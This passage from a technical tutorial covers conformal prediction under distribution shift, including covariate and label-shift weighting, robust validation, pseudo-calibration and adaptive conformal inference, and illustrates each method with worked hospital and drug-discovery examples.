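(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For the 100 cases in the example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 64.

In the wing-noise experiment, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases on average over 5,000 random splits. Weighting with the true likelihood ratio raised this to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues calibrated the unweighted method on a random subset as large as the effective sample size and tested it on unshifted data. Its coverage varied by nearly the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation in this experiment.

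The rule of thumb can be too optimistic because it uses only the weights, while the stability of the threshold also depends on which cases lie near it. In the example, every score above 1.6 belongs to a group B case with a weight of 2.5. A large-sample formula in Pournaderi (2026), *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives a standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets of about 4.6 percentage points. With 64 ordinary cases it would be 3.7 points, so coverage varies as much with the weighted set as it would with only about 42 ordinary cases.

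### Estimating the weights

In practice the hospital rarely knows the likelihood ratio and has to estimate it. The usual method is to pool inputs from both sites, label each with its site, and train a classifier to predict the site. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the input's weight is p/(1−p). In the example, 100 inputs from each hospital would include 20 group B patients from the first and 50 from the second. A good classifier would give a group B patient a probability of 50/70 of coming from the second hospital, so the patient's weight would be 2.5, which is the true likelihood ratio.

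Estimated weights worked well on the wing data. Average coverage was 91.0% with either logistic regression or random forests. But the data had only five inputs, and the researchers had created the shift with a formula that logistic regression can represent exactly. Interval lengths varied more with random forests, which are more flexible, and some intervals were much longer.

In about 2% of cases, the random forests assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the target, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore clipped the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. Clipping makes the threshold more stable but moves it back towards its value for the calibration mix. In the example, capping group B's weight at 2.0 would lower the threshold to 1.55 and coverage at the target to about 89%.

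When the weights are wrong, average coverage falls by at most half their mean absolute error, according to a result of Lei and Candès that Pournaderi cites. Suppose the hospital believes that group B makes up 40% of the target population when the true share is 50%. The weights become 0.75 and 2.0, their mean absolute error is 0.2, and the bound on the loss is 10 percentage points. With these weights the threshold is 1.5, and the actual loss is 2.5 points.

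The bound is loose because only weight errors related to the score affect coverage. Pournaderi simulated data with five inputs, one of which drove both the shift and the amount of noise. Weights from a kernel density estimate, which compares how densely inputs cluster around each point at the two sites, had a mean absolute error of 0.69 when the average weight was 1. This error could reduce coverage by at most about 0.3 percentage points, because most of it came from inputs unrelated to the scores. A user can't count on this at a real target site, because checking it would require outcomes from that site.

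Users can sometimes avoid the estimation problem if the shift has a simple cause. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares its patients' measurements with another hospital but, for privacy, withholds a sensitive variable such as sex and reports only the overall proportion. If men have the same distribution of measurements at both hospitals, and so do women, the likelihood ratio depends on sex alone. It can then be calculated from the proportion of men at each hospital, without comparing many-dimensional distributions. This is a strong assumption because it rules out, for example, the men at one hospital being older than the men at the other.

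Doubly robust methods protect against some errors in the weights by adding a second model, which predicts the chance that a case with given inputs scores below a candidate threshold. The user averages these predictions over the target inputs, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the calibration cases. This correction removes the second model's bias if the weights are right. Wrong weights do no harm when the second model is right, because its errors then average zero.

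In the example, true coverage at threshold 1.6 is 100% for group A and 80% for group B. Suppose the second model wrongly predicts 90% for group B. Its predictions then average 95% over the target. With the right weights, the correction is half of −10 points, which brings the estimate to the true value of 90%. If the weights put group B at 40% instead of 50%, the correction is only −4 points and the estimate is 91%. The remaining error of one point is the product of the two models' errors, 0.1 × 0.1, so it is small when both models are roughly right. Pournaderi cites conformal methods built on this idea by Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, and by Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen. The guarantees of these methods hold only in the limit of large samples.

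### When the sites barely overlap

If group B made up 1% of the calibration data instead of 20%, each group B case would have a weight of 50, and 100 calibration cases would typically include one such patient. The effective sample size would be about four. The prediction set for a new group B patient would contain every possible answer, because that patient's own weight would be a third of the total. For group A patients, the threshold would depend heavily on the score of the one group B patient in the calibration data.

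With exact weights, such large sets are at least a sign of the problem. With estimated weights, this sign is unreliable. A classifier that separates the sites almost perfectly gives extreme probabilities, and small errors in these cause large errors in the odds. Clipping the extreme values also removes the large weight that would have produced an uninformative set.

In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested this situation on five collections of molecules used in drug discovery. They set aside the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each collection for testing and drew the calibration data from the rest. Their method is based on kernel mean matching, which describes each molecule by a large set of features. Instead of estimating the likelihood ratio, it chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the calibration features as close as possible to the target average.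 Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap, here 30, and the weights must average roughly 1.

A selective version handles target molecules that have no counterparts in the calibration data. It also gives each target molecule a number between 0 and 1 and can leave those with low numbers out of the matching, as long as at least a chosen share remains. The researchers set this share at half, dropped the poorly matched molecules and recomputed the weights for the rest. The method makes no prediction for the dropped molecules.

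The table shows how far coverage was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over nine targets from 50% to 90%.

| Property predicted | No weights | Weights from a classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
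| Toxicity to the heart (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, using the classifier's weights was worse than using none. Bounded matching was more dependable, though the classifier did slightly better on heart toxicity. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report as their main result that the selective version reduces the coverage gap by more than half compared with an earlier density-based method. This comparison favors the selective version because it makes predictions for only half of the molecules, presumably the easier half. Without selection, the average reduction compared with the same earlier method is about 19%. On the blood–brain barrier data, even the selective version missed its targets by 21 points on average.

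The accompanying theory explains what the weights should achieve but gives no usable guarantee. It bounds the coverage error by the remaining mismatch between the features, a term for how well the chosen features can describe the scores, and a term that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. At 95% confidence and an effective sample size of 100, the last term alone is about 62 percentage points.

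Declining to answer is still a sensible response to poor overlap. Laghuvarapu and colleagues suggest that a medical model could refer unfamiliar patients to a clinician, with coverage claimed only for the rest. A hospital would have to find out how many patients this affects, since a model that refers half of them may save little work. Weighting can also be combined with rules for selecting cases to act on.

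### A bound for the calibration set in hand

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets, but weighting makes coverage more likely to fall well below the target for any particular set. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) compared weighted and unweighted conformal prediction on four public datasets with an 80% coverage target. Coverage varied more between calibration sets when they introduced a shift and weighted for it. They also proved a training-conditional bound, but a hospital cannot use it to set a threshold because it contains a constant of unknown size.

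Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already given a usable method in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*. It uses rejection sampling to turn the calibration set into a smaller one that looks like a sample from the target. The user keeps each calibration case with probability w/b, where w is the case's weight and b is the largest possible weight. On average, this keeps n/b of the n cases. The user then treats the kept cases as an ordinary calibration set and applies an exact binomial bound to their errors.

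In the two-group example, b is 2.5, so the user keeps every group B case and a quarter of the group A cases, about 20 of each. With 40 cases, 95% confidence in 90% coverage allows no misses, so the threshold is the largest of the 40 scores. The same guarantee would have allowed four misses in an unweighted set of 100.

Park and colleagues tested their method on nine shifts in image data, including changes in the mix of image types and artificial corruption. It met the error bound on all nine, while existing methods, including weighted conformal prediction, did not. The guarantee for weighted conformal prediction holds only on average, so this result does not contradict it. When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues' method uses an interval for each weight and chooses a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within those intervals. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label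 Shift* (2023) adapts the same technique to changes in outcome rates.

Rejection sampling discards many cases when a few weights are very large. In an example from Pournaderi's September 2026 preprint, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the target population. Each case in the subgroup has a weight of about 21, and every other case has a weight of 0.99. Rejection sampling therefore keeps about one case in 21, or 240 out of 5,000, although the other 99% of the target population has hardly changed.

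The preprint keeps every case and raises the level of the weighted quantile from 1−α to 1−α+γ. Let q be the threshold that would give exactly 1−α coverage at the target. If the hospital's threshold is too low, it lies below q. The calibration scores below q then hold at least 1−α+γ of the weight, although their expected share is at most 1−α. A failure therefore requires one particular average of independent terms to exceed its expected value by at least γ. Standard inequalities bound the probability of this, and the user picks γ to make it at most δ.

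γ depends mainly on the average weight among the share α of the target population with the largest weights, because in the worst case the misses are exactly the cases in that share. With α = 0.05, the subgroup makes up about a fifth of that share, so the average is 5.2 instead of 21. For 5,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the simpler of the preprint's two formulas raises the level from 95% to about 96.7%.

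There is no such gain in the two-group example. Group B makes up half of the target, so it fills the whole 10% tail, and the average weight there equals the maximum of 2.5. The method helps when large weights are confined to a group that makes up less than α of the target.

Pournaderi compared the methods in simulations of the rare subgroup. The table shows how much wider the median interval was than with weighted intervals that have no margin for confidence. Weighted intervals without that margin fail for roughly half of all calibration sets.

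| Calibration cases | Raised weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with clipped weights | No weights, 96% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19% | 37% | 12% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8% | 8% | 7% |

The last column shows the simplest method, which is to ignore the shift and calibrate for 96% coverage. The subgroup's share of the population grows by one percentage point, so even if the sets missed all the additional patients, the overall miss rate would rise by only one point, and the hospital can still be confident of 95% coverage at the target. With 5,000 cases or fewer, this method did as well as any of the weighted ones. It fails when the mix changes by more than α, as in the two-group example, where 30% of the population changes.

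Rejection sampling also adds randomness of its own, whereas the raised weighted quantile always gives the same threshold for the same data. Repeating rejection sampling 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 cases gave thresholds whose coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%. Two analysts with the same data could therefore report different prediction sets, which is awkward for a regulator or an auditor.

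However, the new method requires the tail average of the weights and the mean squared weight as well as the maximum, which is all that rejection sampling requires. These can be estimated from unlabelled inputs at the original site, but this is hard when some subgroups are rare. With 5,000 calibration cases and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the widening was 29% for the new method and 19% for rejection sampling. The new method was slightly better with 100,000 unlabelled inputs, and clearly better only with a million.

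The evidence for the new method is mixed in other ways too. Rejection sampling with clipped weights gave the narrowest intervals on each of four public datasets with stronger artificial shifts. The preprint has a single author, and its main comparisons assume the likelihood ratio is known. A hospital with a few thousand cases should probably start with rejection sampling or, for a small shift, the unweighted method with a stricter target.

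None of these bounds applies to the rare subgroup on its own, and 5,000 calibration cases would include only two or three of its members, too few to set a separate threshold for it.

### What unlabelled data cannot check

Every method so far assumes that the outcome has the same relation to the input at both sites. The hospital can use unlabelled inputs from the target site to see how the mix has changed and to check the weights and the overlap, but not to test this assumption. Two target populations with identical inputs but different outcomes would produce the same weights and the same threshold, even if coverage were adequate in only one of them.

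An unrecorded variable can cause such a difference. Suppose half of group B in the calibration data have had earlier surgery, which the inputs don't record. Scores are spread evenly between 1 and 2 for patients who have had surgery and between 0 and 1 for those who haven't, so group B's scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 2. At the second hospital, 80% of group B have had surgery. The groups are still half and half, and the weighted threshold is still 1.6, but it now covers 68% of group B instead of 80%, and overall coverage is 84% instead of 90%.

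Laghuvarapu and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for molecules measured under comparable conditions, because physical laws determine their properties. It is harder to defend for grades of spinal narrowing, which depend partly on the radiologist. If radiologists at the second hospital call more borderline discs moderate, the same scan can have a different correct grade at each hospital.

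Adding inputs can make the assumption more credible. If the hospitals recorded earlier surgery, the weights could correct for it. But the sites may also differ on each added input, which tends to reduce overlap, make the weights more extreme and shrink the effective sample. No added input would correct for a difference in how the radiologists grade, which only outcomes from the second hospital would reveal.

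## When outcome rates change or the change is unknown

The assumption behind covariate weighting fails when a disease becomes more common, because the same symptoms then indicate a higher chance of disease. Findings that mean a 50% chance of disease at 10% prevalence mean a 79% chance at 30% prevalence. The hospital can correct for this change under the label shift assumption, which is that findings are distributed the same way at both sites among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. If the hospital doesn't know what kind of change has happened, it can enlarge its prediction sets to allow for any shift up to a chosen size, or label some cases at the new site.

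### One weight per class

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapted weighted conformal prediction to this setting. They consider label shift reasonable where diseases cause symptoms, for example when a hospital trains a model in ordinary times and then uses it in a pandemic. The weight of a calibration case depends only on its class y:

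w(y) = q(y)/p(y),

where p(y) is the share of class y in the calibration population and q(y) its share at the target. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a patient with the disease and 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 for a patient without it.

These weights follow from the likelihood ratio of a case, meaning its input and outcome together. The probability of a case is the proportion of cases in its class multiplied by the probability of its input within that class. Under label shift, the second factor is the same at both sites, so it cancels in the ratio and leaves q(y)/p(y). The argument for covariate shift then applies with the new weights.

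Here is an example with invented coverage rates and a 90% target.

| Patients | Share in calibration data | Share at target | Weight | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, weighted threshold | Coverage, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With disease | 10% | 30% | 3 | 45% | 69% | 90% |
| Without disease | 90% | 70% | 7/9 | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| All, at the target | | | | 80% | 90% | 90% |

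The ordinary threshold covers 90% of patients at the old prevalence but only 80% at the new one. Weighting raises the threshold to restore 90% coverage overall, but the raised threshold still covers only 69% of patients with the disease.

Unlike in covariate weighting, the hospital does not know a new patient's weight, because the weight depends on the patient's unknown class. It therefore tests each candidate label using that label's weight. Suppose there are 100 calibration cases, 10 with the disease, and every case without the disease scores lower than every case with it. The diseased cases have a total weight of 30 and the others have a total weight of 70. Testing the label "disease" raises the overall total from 100 to 103. The cases at or below the threshold must make up 90% of that, or 92.7, which requires eight of the ten diseased cases. Testing "no disease" raises the total only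 to 100.8, so seven diseased cases are enough and the threshold is slightly lower.

In a simulation with three classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that ordinary prediction sets fell short of the target coverage after the class shares changed, and that weighting restored it. On wine quality data, coverage was close to the target with the true weights and slightly low with estimated weights. They note that the correction matters less when the classes are easy to tell apart, because coverage is then high for every class, whatever the shares.

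The alternative, shown in the last column of the table, is to calibrate each class separately. The guarantee then holds within each class, and therefore at any prevalence, so the hospital does not need to know or estimate the new rates. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, this is a stronger requirement than coverage at one particular prevalence, so the sets may be larger. When the disease is the outcome that matters, 69% coverage of it is poor, and separate thresholds are preferable if there are enough cases.

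### Estimating the new prevalence

A hospital may not know how common the disease is at the new site, but under label shift it can work this out from the model's predictions there. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and these rates are the same at both sites. If the prevalence at the target is π, the model flags a share 0.8π + 0.1(1−π) of patients there. If it flags 31% of them, then

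π = (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted class occurs with each true class. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of cases at the original site with predicted class i and true class j, and let μᵢ be the share of target cases with predicted class i. Then μ = Cw, so the weights are w = C⁻¹μ. Podkopaev and Ramdas used this method, called black box shift estimation. It requires labelled cases from the original site, separate from the calibration set, and unlabelled cases from the target.

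The prevalence estimate is more precise when the model separates the classes well. With 500 target patients, the flag rate of 31% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of about three points for the prevalence. For a weak model that flags 30% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, the divisor is 0.10 and the standard error rises to about 19 points. Errors in the confusion matrix add further uncertainty. With estimated weights, the coverage guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas separate thresholds for each class have an exact guarantee at any sample size. Still, estimating a few class weights is usually easier than estimating a likelihood ratio over many inputs.

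### When label shift is the wrong assumption

Prevalence often changes for reasons that also change how patients appear in the data. A hospital that starts screening people without symptoms finds milder disease, and a new scanner changes every patient's images. When the outcome is itself a reading of the input, such as a radiologist's grade of a scan, covariate shift may describe the change better.

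Suppose the disease is milder at the new site, so the model flags only 60% of patients who have it. If the true prevalence is 30%, the model flags 25% of all patients. The formula still assumes that it flags 80% of diseased patients, so it gives a prevalence of 21%. The class weights are then too weak, and the scores of diseased patients at the original site no longer represent those at the new one. The hospital could miss the error because 21% is a plausible prevalence. A larger violation can give an impossible answer, such as a negative prevalence when the model flags fewer than 10% of patients. The hospital can also check whether any mixture of the two classes' output distributions at the original site reproduces the outputs at the new site. A poor fit rules out label shift, although the fit can also be good when label shift doesn't hold.

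The same difficulty arises in chemistry. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, a 2025 workshop paper, weights each score by the same ratio of label probabilities in the two settings. This produces intervals for properties such as solubility, potency and toxicity without retraining the model. The paper is motivated by the fact that experimental conditions often differ from those behind the training data, but this difference does not by itself produce a label shift. If a new assay reads every potency 10% too high, the molecules with a given measured potency are no longer the same kind of molecules. Laghuvarapu and colleagues' argument that physical laws determine a molecule's properties favours covariate shift instead. A chemist who uses either set of weights needs to justify the choice by how the data arose.

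### Allowing for a shift of limited size

If the hospital cannot identify the change, it may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. One measure of size is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. Suppose this distance is at most 0.05 between the calibration and target populations. For a threshold fixed before the new patient arrives, the true label is then at most five percentage points less likely to score at or below the threshold in the target population than in the calibration population. Calibrating at 95% therefore keeps average coverage at 90% or more.

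With 100 calibration cases, this means using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. The 96th score is also the one needed for 95% confidence in 90% coverage without a shift. The same margin cannot serve both purposes, so if the hospital wants that confidence under the shift as well, it needs an even higher threshold.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound. It allows each calibration case its own weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user fixes without looking at the data. Let Z be the sequence of calibration cases and the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Coverage falls below 1−α by at most

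Σ wᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is total variation distance. The bound makes no assumption about how the cases depend on one another. If they are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

The proof starts by treating a randomly chosen case as the new one. Each case is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and the actual new case has weight 1. By the definition of a weighted quantile, the chosen case scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. The actual new case is fixed rather than chosen at random, but swapping it with case i changes the probability of coverage by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging these changes over the random choice gives the bound.

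Fixed weights are useful when some calibration cases are more relevant than others. Suppose 500 cases are recent and come from populations within 0.02 of the target, while 500 older ones come from populations up to 0.20 away. For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that a distance of d between two cases gives a swap distance of at most 2d − d², which is 0.04 for the recent cases and 0.36 for the older ones. With equal weights, the possible loss of coverage is about 20 percentage points. Giving the older cases a weight of 0.1 reduces it to about 7 points, and dropping them reduces it to 4. (For a series that drifts steadily, the weights can decline with age. Online correction, which adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, is another option.)

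This general bound can be nearly twice as large as necessary for a simple shift, because a swap changes two positions in the sequence. For a distance of 0.05, it allows a loss of up to 9.75 points, compared with 5 under the direct argument. The direct argument requires a threshold that does not depend on the new patient, so it applies to split conformal prediction but not to full conformal prediction.

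A total-variation margin is impractical for large shifts. When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.20, so guaranteeing 90% coverage would require calibrating at 110%, which is impossible. Coverage in the example fell by only 10 points, because the shift moved 20% of the population from a class with 95% coverage to one with 45%. The bound must allow for the worst case, in which coverage for the patients who move falls from 100% to 0%. Barber and colleagues note that their bound also holds when the distance is measured between distributions of scores instead of distributions of whole cases. Score distances can be much smaller because they ignore changes in inputs that do not affect the model's errors, but measuring them requires outcomes from the target population.

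### Robust validation and the choice of radius

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that protects against a shift to any population within a chosen divergence ρ of the calibration population. A divergence measures how far the likelihood ratio between two populations is from 1. The chi-squared version is half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. The populations within ρ form a ball of radius ρ, and the method uses the highest threshold that any of them would require.

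The user does not have to search the ball. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a higher level β, which depends only on α, ρ and the type of divergence. For the chi-squared version, β solves

β − √(2ρβ(1−β)) = 1−α.

For a 90% target, a radius of 0.01 raises the level to 93.5% and a radius of 0.05 raises it to 96.1%. The rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% has a divergence of ½(0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (2/9)²) = 0.22, which requires a level of 98.4%. The class weights handled the same rise with a threshold that covers 96% of the calibration population. The level is higher here because it must allow for any shift of that size. The threshold also needs a small correction for the size of the calibration set. With 100 cases and a radius of 0.22, the corrected threshold is the largest calibration score.

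The guarantee covers changes in inputs, outcomes or both, but only if the true divergence is within the radius, and theory alone can't determine how large the radius must be. Cauchois and colleagues propose inferring the radius from variation in the existing data. They look for large regions of the inputs where the scores are high, such as all patients for whom some combination of measurements falls between two values. They then find the threshold that gives the desired coverage even in the worst of these regions, and use the corresponding radius. One version of the method samples many directions in which patients might differ, and another regresses the scores on the inputs to find the most harmful direction.

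The reasoning is that future patients could differ from present ones as much as groups of present patients differ from each other. Cauchois and colleagues describe this reasoning as well motivated but heuristic. It seems sensible when the mix of familiar patients changes. It is little help with a new scanner or a new way of coding outcomes, which may have no parallel in the calibration data. Even careful attempts to reproduce the same conditions can fail. Cauchois and colleagues cite work in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, and models' error rates rose by 50% to 100%.

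Divergence balls also describe some shifts badly. If a noisier scanner raises every score by 0.01, the threshold needs to rise by only 0.01, but the divergence can be large or even infinite because the new scores need not coincide with any old ones. Wasserstein distance suits this kind of change better because it measures how far cases must move to turn one population into the other. Later methods use this distance or related ones, such as the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows most scores to move a little and a few to move arbitrarily far. If at most 5% of scores can change arbitrarily and the rest rise by at most 0.03, the hospital can calibrate at 95% and add 0.03 to the threshold, which keeps 90% coverage.

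In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) give a bound of this type for classifiers. They assume that class shares stay fixed while the images within each class change, which is the opposite of label shift. The loss of coverage is at most the product of three numbers: how far any image moves, how sensitive the score is to that movement, and how densely the scores can cluster. They suggest treating the first number as a known limit where physics constrains the disturbance, as it may for sensor noise. A hospital could obtain such a limit by repeatedly scanning the same patients on two machines, but there is no comparable experiment for a change in referral practice.

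### Calibrating on the model's own labels

Another method, pseudo-calibration, treats the model's predictions on unlabelled target cases as the true labels and calibrates on them. It captures changes in the inputs, but the threshold tends to be too low because the predicted label is by definition the one that fits best, so its score is never higher than the true label's. Siahkali and colleagues use a score that compares a label with its strongest rival. With that score, unless the threshold is infinite, a set made this way holds at most one label, so its coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

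Their remedy replaces the predicted label with a random one when the model's confidence is below a cut-off. Random labels have higher scores, so they raise the threshold. The user sets the cut-off on labelled data from the original site so that coverage there reaches the target, then applies it to the new site. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100), changing the images' appearance and adding noise. The table shows coverage against an 80% target, with the average set size in brackets.

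| Images and strength of noise | Labelled cases from the original site | Model's own labels | With random labels where uncertain | Labelled cases from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.7 | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| Digits, 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| 10 classes, 0.9 | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| 100 classes, 0.3 | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
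| 100 classes, 0.7 | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Using the model's labels alone was often worse than not adapting. The random labels helped in every row, but coverage still ranged from 53% to 93%. On 100 classes with mild noise, the sets were more than twice as large as those from calibration on labelled target cases. They were larger because coverage overshot the target; at equal coverage, the two methods' sets were nearly the same size. A user without labels cannot tell whether coverage is above or below the target.

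The theory guarantees that random labels never reduce coverage below that of plain pseudo-calibration, but not that coverage reaches the target, because the lower bound on coverage subtracts a measure of the classifier's errors. Siahkali and colleagues did not test medical images, and their results give little reason to rely on pseudo-calibration where a missed diagnosis could cause serious harm.

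### When hospitals record different things

Some differences between hospitals can be detected without outcome data. One hospital may measure blood lactate in nearly every intensive-care patient and another only in those who seem very ill, so their patterns of missing values differ. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, studied this in GOSSIS, a multi-hospital collection of intensive-care records, and in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Boston. On GOSSIS, standard conformal prediction covered the intended 90% of patients overall, but only 82% of a group with few missing values.

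A group's shortfall in coverage can be divided into two parts. One arises because the group's scores differ from those of the pooled calibration set, and the other because the group's scores differ between hospitals. Suppose the target is 90%, and the pooled threshold covers 84% of the group at the original hospital and 82% at the new one. Pooling then accounts for six points of the shortfall, and the change of hospital for two. Calibrating the group separately removes only the six points due to pooling. Separate calibration is worthwhile when this gain outweighs the disadvantage of having fewer calibration cases in each group.

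Their rule for choosing the groups needs no outcomes from the new hospital:

1. For each variable, compare how often it is missing at the two hospitals.
2. Choose the variable with the largest difference.
3. Calibrate separately for patients who have that value and patients who lack it.

On GOSSIS, the largest gap between groups fell from 2.8–4.4 percentage points to 1.5–2.1, and the average set size changed by less than 1%. On MIMIC-IV, the gap fell from 4.9–7.5 points to 2.6–4.6. The groups also stay the same when the hospital updates its model, because they depend only on which values are missing.

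The eight-point shortfall in the low-missingness group is larger than any of the starting gaps on GOSSIS, so these figures presumably use a different measure or grouping and don't show that the rule repairs that shortfall. The rule is also a proxy, since the variable whose recording changed most may not be the one that best separates easy patients from hard ones. Still, it barely enlarges the prediction sets and uses information that any hospital has before launch.

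### Labelling local cases as the baseline

A hospital that has a random sample of cases from the new site, with their outcomes, can calibrate on that sample alone and avoid most of these assumptions. Even 29 cases are enough for 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Any correction in this section has to do better than this recalibration to justify its assumptions. For example, estimating a prevalence from 500 unlabelled patients may save little time if a clinician can label 100 of them in a few days.

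Local labels are less attractive when the outcome takes years to appear, requires a biopsy or is rare. At 2% prevalence, a hospital needs about 450 labelled patients to expect nine with the disease, the minimum for a separate threshold at α = 0.1. If label shift is a credible assumption, the hospital would do better to keep the class-wise thresholds from the original site.

| What the deployer knows about the new site | Method | Main weakness |
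|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for a random sample of recent cases | Calibrate on that sample | Too few cases of rare classes |
| Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the sites overlap | Covariate weighting | Unrecorded differences between patients |
| Only outcome rates have changed, and the new rates are known or can be estimated | Class weights | Coverage may stay low for the rarer class |
| Only outcome rates have changed, to unknown or varying levels | One threshold per class | Larger sets; needs enough cases of each class |
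| The total-variation distance is at most d, with d below α | Calibrate at 1−α+d | No way to verify d without outcomes |
| The divergence is at most ρ | Robust validation | The radius is a judgement; sets may be much larger |
| No score can rise by more than a known amount | Add that amount to the threshold | Needs a physical or experimental limit |
| Hospitals record different variables | Separate thresholds by missingness | Leaves any shift within the groups |
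| Unlabelled inputs and nothing else | Pseudo-calibration, for exploration only | Coverage can be far too low or too high |

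## Prediction intervals for time series

Online conformal prediction corrects the threshold after every outcome, instead of setting it once as a hospital does when it recalibrates on local cases. It suits settings where outcomes keep arriving, such as a monitor that forecasts a patient's blood pressure an hour ahead. For any sequence of data, it keeps the long-run share of outcomes that fall outside their prediction intervals close to α. However, many of these misses can still occur in a single night, and the method only helps if outcomes arrive soon enough to correct later forecasts.

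Successive readings from one patient are not exchangeable because errors close in time resemble each other. If the last few forecasts were far off, the next one probably will be too, so its score is not equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. Suppose the overnight forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 mmHg, which gives a threshold of 9 mmHg at α = 0.1. In the morning the patient deteriorates, and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 mmHg. The same threshold then covers 45% of readings. A hospital's daily admissions show similar patterns because they differ between winter and summer, and a change in referrals can last for months.

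### Many patients or one long series

A hospital with 24 hourly forecasts for each of 500 earlier patients has 12,000 errors, but only the 500 patients are exchangeable with the next patient. The hospital should therefore reduce each patient's errors to a single score, such as the largest absolute error. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, and a band extending that far above and below each forecast contains all 24 of a new patient's readings with a probability of at least 90%. If later hours are harder to forecast, the hospital can divide each error by the typical error for that hour in the training data, so that the hardest hours don't set the width for the whole day.

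A band that must hold for all 24 hours is wide. Conformal risk control can use a less strict target, where the loss is the share of a patient's hours that fall outside the band. The hospital widens the band until this share averages at most 9.8% over the 500 patients. The expected share for a new patient is then at most 10%.

Both methods allow any dependence between one patient's hourly values and require only that the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A hospital's daily admissions, however, form a single series with no comparable series to calibrate on, so the hospital has to calibrate on that series' past and allow for change over time.

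### Correcting the level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, does this with a working level αₜ that replaces the fixed α. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method. At each time t, the user

1. takes the 1−αₜ quantile of the recent scores as the threshold and issues the interval;
2. waits for the outcome, and sets errₜ to 1 if the interval missed it and 0 otherwise;
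3. updates the working level to αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a step size.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss moves the level from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next interval's target coverage is 94.5%, and nine hits return the level to 0.1. The interval includes every possible value if the level falls below zero and is empty if the level rises above one.

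These two extremes keep the level between −γ and 1+γ, because an interval that includes everything cannot miss and an empty one cannot hit. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses).

Since the left side is limited, so is the difference between the number of misses and αT. Gibbs and Candès conclude that

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

For 1,000 steps with α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the number of misses lies between 81 and 119. The result involves no probability and holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose.

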